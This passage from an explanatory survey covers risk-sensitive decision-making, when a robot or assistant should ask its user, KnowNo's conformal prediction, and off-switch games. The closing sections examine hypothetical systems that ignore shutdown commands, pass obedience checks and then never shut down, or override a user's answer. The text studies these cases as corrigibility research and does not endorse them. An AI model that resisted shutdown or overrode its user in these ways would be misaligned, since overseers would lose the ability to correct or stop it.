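where q is any set of probabilities that gives each possibility at most 1/α times its true probability. At α = 100% this is the ordinary average, and as α approaches zero it becomes the worst case. At α = 20%, the hurried rider's probability can rise from 10% to 50%, so the fast route costs 0.5 × 33 + 0.5 × 24 = 28.5. At α = 10% it costs 33, while the steady route costs only 25.4 even with the carsick rider on the list. That rider still counts, but no longer decides the matter alone.

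*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) applies this measure to rewards learned from demonstrations. It optimizes a policy for a balance between average performance and CVaR across the reward functions the user may have. One version scores each policy relative to the demonstrator's own behaviour. This partly solves the problem of the user who objects to everything, because someone who dislikes all trips equally also dislikes the demonstrated one, so the dislike cancels out. The original method uses linear programming, and *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends it to tasks with continuous states and actions, which most physical machines have.

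### Doubt about the rider and risk on the road

CVaR can express caution about a preference or an outcome, and a designer needs to know which one the car is using it for. Capponi, Ghanadan and Stern (2017), in *Risk-Sensitive Cooperative Games for Human-Machine Systems*, call doubt about the user "human-driven" risk and unpredictable conditions "context-driven" risk. In their model, the user judges a risky trip by a personal risk measure, and the machine applies a second measure to its uncertainty about the user's type. Once the machine learns that type, the second measure has no effect.

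Suppose the car looks at the worst tenth of cases, and the rider then says, reliably, that only the average time matters.

| What the car is cautious about | Worst tenth on the fast route | Choice before the answer | Choice after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rider's preference | 33 (the hurried rider) | Steady | Fast |
| The outcome of the trip | 60 minutes (the jam) | Steady | Steady |

The car that is cautious about outcomes ignores what the rider has just told it. The rider should decide how cautious to be about traffic jams, while the designer or the company should decide how cautious to be about misjudging the rider. The company may have its own reasons for caution. Capponi and colleagues give the example of an investment firm whose software buys risky assets because of a wrong guess about a client, which reflects badly on the firm.

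*A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, tested on simulated robots, for learning from a fixed set of comparisons when the robot cannot ask for more. Some trajectories appear in many comparisons and others in few, but the usual Bradley-Terry fit does not show how reliable each score is. The method therefore uses each trajectory's wins and losses to estimate a probability distribution for how often it would beat an average one. If one trajectory has won 3 of 4 comparisons and another 75 of 100, both have an estimated win rate of 75%, but the standard deviation is 19 percentage points for the first and 4 for the second. The reward model learns these spreads as well as the averages, and the policy then maximizes CVaR, here the average of the lowest rewards.

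They tested it on two simulated robots, an "ant" and a "swimmer", that had to reach a destination. The direct route crossed a risky region where random noise disturbed their movements. The table gives results over 100 test runs, with each experiment repeated four times.

| Method | Ant: mean reward | Ant: worst 10% | Ant: steps in risky region | Swimmer: mean reward | Swimmer: worst 10% | Swimmer: steps in risky region |
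|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty-aware method | −1,896 | −2,215 | 22 | −2,913 | −3,498 | 114 |
| Same, without the learned prior | −2,061 | −2,577 | 44 | −2,711 | −3,856 | 252 |
| Same, with a risk-neutral policy | −1,768 | −2,635 | 53 | −2,575 | −4,070 | 231 |
| Several reward models, cautious policy | −1,677 | −2,592 | 51 | −2,791 | −3,792 | 220 |
| Standard preference learning | −1,815 | −3,092 | 58 | −2,822 | −4,513 | 333 |
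| Standard, with a distribution over returns | −1,583 | −2,922 | 69 | −2,698 | −4,316 | 317 |
| Policy learned directly from preferences | −1,819 | −2,804 | 46 | −2,498 | −3,981 | 294 |

The uncertainty-aware method had the best results in the worst tenth of runs and spent about half as long in the risky region as the next-best method. The tradeoff was a lower mean reward, which was the lowest of all seven methods for the swimmer and the second lowest for the ant.

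It is less clear that the robots were being careful about a preference. Noisy movement made the trajectories in the risky region more varied, so each of them appeared in fewer comparisons, and the reward was uncertain in the same places that were physically dangerous. In a home, uncertainty and danger can occur separately. For example, a robot may have few comparisons about a harmless new vase and hundreds about a staircase. A program also generated the preference labels for these two tasks from the true rewards and the steps in the risky region, so the results do not show how the method handles a person's inconsistent answers.

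Caution may not always lower average performance. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) trained language models with similar risk measures and found no statistically significant drop in how often people preferred the answers. Caution may still lower a robot's average performance because, unlike a chatbot, a robot may have to take a longer route to be safe.

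### What a question is worth

The value of a question is the lowest average cost the car can achieve without the answer, minus the average cost if it chooses after hearing the answer. For the two routes, this is 24.9 − 24.1 = 0.8 minutes, so asking is worthwhile only if the interruption bothers the rider less than 48 seconds of extra travel would.

A perfect answer is worth about five seconds when the chance of a hurried rider is 1%, and 30 seconds at 50%, where the car is most unsure. It is worth most, about 53 seconds, when the chance is one in nine, because the two routes are then equally good on average and the answer is most useful for choosing between them. The information-gain formula used during training would favour asking at 50%. That suits a robot preparing for many future tasks, but a car making one decision now should ask only if the answer could change that decision.

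The rider may also answer incorrectly. If this happens with probability ε and the car follows the answer, the average cost is 24.1 + 1.7ε. If asking takes no time, it is worthwhile as long as fewer than 47% of answers are wrong. If it takes half a minute of the rider's time, the limit falls to 18%.

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes a decision-maker foreseeably worse off. The proof assumes that the decision-maker maximizes expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Neth (2025) points out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that agents who give special weight to the worst cases may refuse free information because it might mislead them.

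The two routes show how this could happen. Suppose a car minimizes the average cost of the worst tenth of cases and can ask a question that adds no cost and that riders answer correctly 99% of the time. Without asking, it takes the steady route at a cost of 25. If it asks and follows the answer, there is a 0.1% chance that a hurried rider answers wrongly and ends up on the fast route. This raises the average over the worst tenth to 25.08, so the car does not ask, although asking would cut the ordinary average by almost a minute. A car that averages over the worst fifth would ask, because asking lowers that average from 25 to 24.6. Designers who want a machine to be cautious and still ask questions therefore need to check that its rule for caution does not stop it from asking.

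### KnowNo, a robot that asks when several options remain

A robot needs trustworthy probabilities to use these formulas. A large language model can give a confidence for each possible interpretation of a command, but these figures are often wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, which was developed for robots that take spoken or written instructions. KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns unreliable confidence scores into a set of options with a known chance of containing the right one.

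Suppose a user tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The language model proposes four possible actions, and the system adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then assigns a confidence score to each of the five.

Before using the robot, the designers calibrate it on N example scenarios, typically 400, in which they know what the user wanted. For each one they record a score:

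κ = 1 − (the model's confidence in the right option)

A high score means that the model had little confidence in the correct answer. If the robot is allowed to fail in at most a fraction ε of cases, the designers sort the N scores from lowest to highest and use the one at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ as the threshold q. With 400 examples and ε = 15%, q is the 341st lowest score. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option in which the model's confidence is at least 1 − q.

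If q is 0.8, for example, the robot keeps all options with a confidence of at least 20%. If its confidence is 55% for the plastic bowl and 30% for the metal one, it keeps both and asks the user to choose. If the figures are 85% and 10%, it keeps only the plastic bowl and goes ahead without asking.

The method works because, if a new scenario comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of the 401 scores. The score is therefore among the lowest 341 at least 85% of the time, and when it is, the set contains the right option. This holds even if the model's confidence figures are poor. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences and use the lowest confidence in each. They also make the threshold slightly stricter to allow for an unlucky set of examples.

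In one test, a real robot arm had to sort toy food to suit a simulated person, with only partial information about that person's tastes and a target success rate of 75%. In the kitchen test, a mobile robot faced ambiguous and sometimes unsafe commands, with a target of 85%. The "simple set" baseline adds up the model's uncalibrated confidence scores, and Ren and colleagues tuned it to match KnowNo's rate of correct plans.

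| Test and method | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting, simple set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Kitchen, simple set | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | Never |

Asking for help nearly doubled the success rate in the sorting task, but the robot needed help at least once in 92% of trials. The commands were deliberately ambiguous, so the robot might ask fewer questions in an ordinary household. The kitchen robot met its planning target but completed only 76% of tasks, because the guarantee does not cover failures of vision or movement.

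The guarantee also assumes that people help faithfully and that new scenarios resemble the calibration examples. It holds on average across scenarios, so a robot could meet its target and still fail most of the time for a user with unusual tastes. Ren and colleagues suggest the robot could collect its examples in the user's home, but labelling 400 of them took about 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and 4 hours for longer ones. The target also includes cases where the robot asks for help, so its unaided choices may be right less often. With an 85% target, a robot that asks in two thirds of cases could be wrong in 45% of the rest if all its failures happen there.

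When the researchers switched to GPT-3.5, a weaker language model for this task, the share of correct plans stayed at 87% but the help rate rose to 86%. Robots using today's much better models should therefore need to ask fewer questions, although no model can work out which of two equally suitable bowls someone has in mind. The newer systems of Peng and colleagues (2025) and Merker and colleagues (2026), described earlier, have improved how robots decide what to ask about and when to stop asking. Neither offers a guarantee like KnowNo's, and it would be valuable to combine such a guarantee with these improvements.

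### Letting the user stop the machine

A machine can also ask by proposing an action and letting the user veto it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, examine when a machine has a reason to allow this. A robot can act at once, which gives the user a value U that the robot does not know. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait, so that the user can let it proceed or switch it off. Its gain from waiting is

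Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0)

where π(U) is the probability that the user lets the robot proceed. A perfectly rational user does so exactly when U is positive, and Δ is then never negative. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative.

Neth gives figures for a software assistant that may book an expensive hotel. In the first case, the assistant considers all values from −40 to 60 equally likely, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If it waits for the user's answer, the user approves 60% of the time and gains 30 on average in those cases, so waiting is worth 18. In the second case, the values run from −10 to 90, and waiting adds almost nothing. The last column shows how often the user's answer can be misleading before the assistant does better by not waiting.

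| Possible values of booking | Book at once | Wait, reliable answers | Waiting stops paying when misleading answers exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |

So the machine has to be unsure, and the user's choices have to be informative enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula for the case where the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

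Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·P(correction)

The slope π′ measures how strongly the user's decision responds to the real value of the action. A correction is a decision that goes against the robot's best guess. If the user presses the switch at random, the slope is zero and the robot only loses by waiting. One example is a car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car already has the information it needs to act correctly, and the toddler's choices add little, so giving the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible.

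In simulations, the user gained the most when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence, so a designer cannot solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible. Extra doubt reduced that gain more when the robot had more actions to choose from. The robot's incentive to ask also fades as it learns. A car that has driven someone for years may put the chance that they are in a hurry at 0.1%, and asking is then worth only half a second of the rider's time.

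Waiting can fail even with a perfectly rational user, if each side knows something the other does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code to delete some files. Only the user knows which operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which one the code is for.

| Operating system | Old code | New code |
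|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

All four cases are equally likely. If the assistant always waits, the user, who cannot see the type of code, stops the code on the old system and lets it run on the new one, for an average of +1. The average rises to +1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only with new code. A car that has detected ice and a rider who knows about an appointment are in a similar position. If either could tell the other everything, the better-informed one could safely decide alone. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the user more, but not all, of the missing information sometimes makes it optimal for the machine to wait less often.

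### When the model of the user is wrong

All these results assume that the machine has a sound model of what the user might want. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that people need an off switch most when this is false. In Carey's example, a safe plan is worth 1, and a risky plan is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, depending on the user's preferences. One system in ten has a sign error in its reward function and calculates 54 instead of −50. It always follows the risky plan, and it ignores a command to shut down because it calculates that shutting down would only lose value. These systems lose 50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers the average by 2.5, more than the working systems can make up. No instructions from the user can prevent this. If the engineers hard-code the shutdown instead, the user can order the safe plan and stop any system that disobeys,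 for an average of 0.9.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that a robot with a correct model can serve an imperfect user better than one that obeys every order. In the paper's simulations, robots whose models lacked features the user cared about disobeyed too often, while those with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary, which is the safer mistake. The paper therefore proposes a trial period in which the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks how often its model, given only a single order, would have led it to obey. If the model would often have led it to disobey, the model probably lacks a feature, and the robot keeps obeying. This protected users when features were missing and did not make them worse off in the long run when none were.

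Carey replies that the check can depend on the part of the robot that is faulty. Suppose a robot cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. Because the user's orders always appear under that name, the robot predicts them perfectly and passes the trial. It then performs the bad action, so if the good one was shutting down, the robot will never shut down again.

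Another reply is that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) makes this point, but also shows that a correct implementation may not be enough, because the incentive to wait can disappear if the game repeats, the user makes mistakes or feedback takes time or effort. All of these are normal for a car or a household robot. Freedman and Gleave still see some value in machines that defer most of the time, since this might prevent the worst outcomes. Neth is less reassured, because a single failure to defer can do irreversible harm. A machine can also listen to the user and then ignore the answer. In Neth's second hotel example, if 2% of answers were misleading, the assistant would book the room whatever the user said.

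*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes a design that doesn't rely on uncertainty. It ranks deference and access to the off switch above task reward, so no amount of task reward can outweigh them. This removes the incentive problem in Carey's example, but a machine that always defers would also obey the toddler, so someone still has to decide whose commands count.

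Carey proposes a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the software is wrong. The machine must also have no incentive to disable or avoid the module. This is difficult to ensure for a very capable system, but much easier for a robot arm whose emergency stop cuts the power to its motors. Many physical machines pose a harder problem because switching them off is not safe. The original game gives shutdown a fixed value of zero, but a car that stops dead on a motorway may cause a crash, and a person with type 1 diabetes cannot go without insulin for long. For these machines, the shutdown module must start a safe fallback, such as pulling over or giving a fixed background dose of insulin, and engineers need to verify the fallback as carefully as the module itself.
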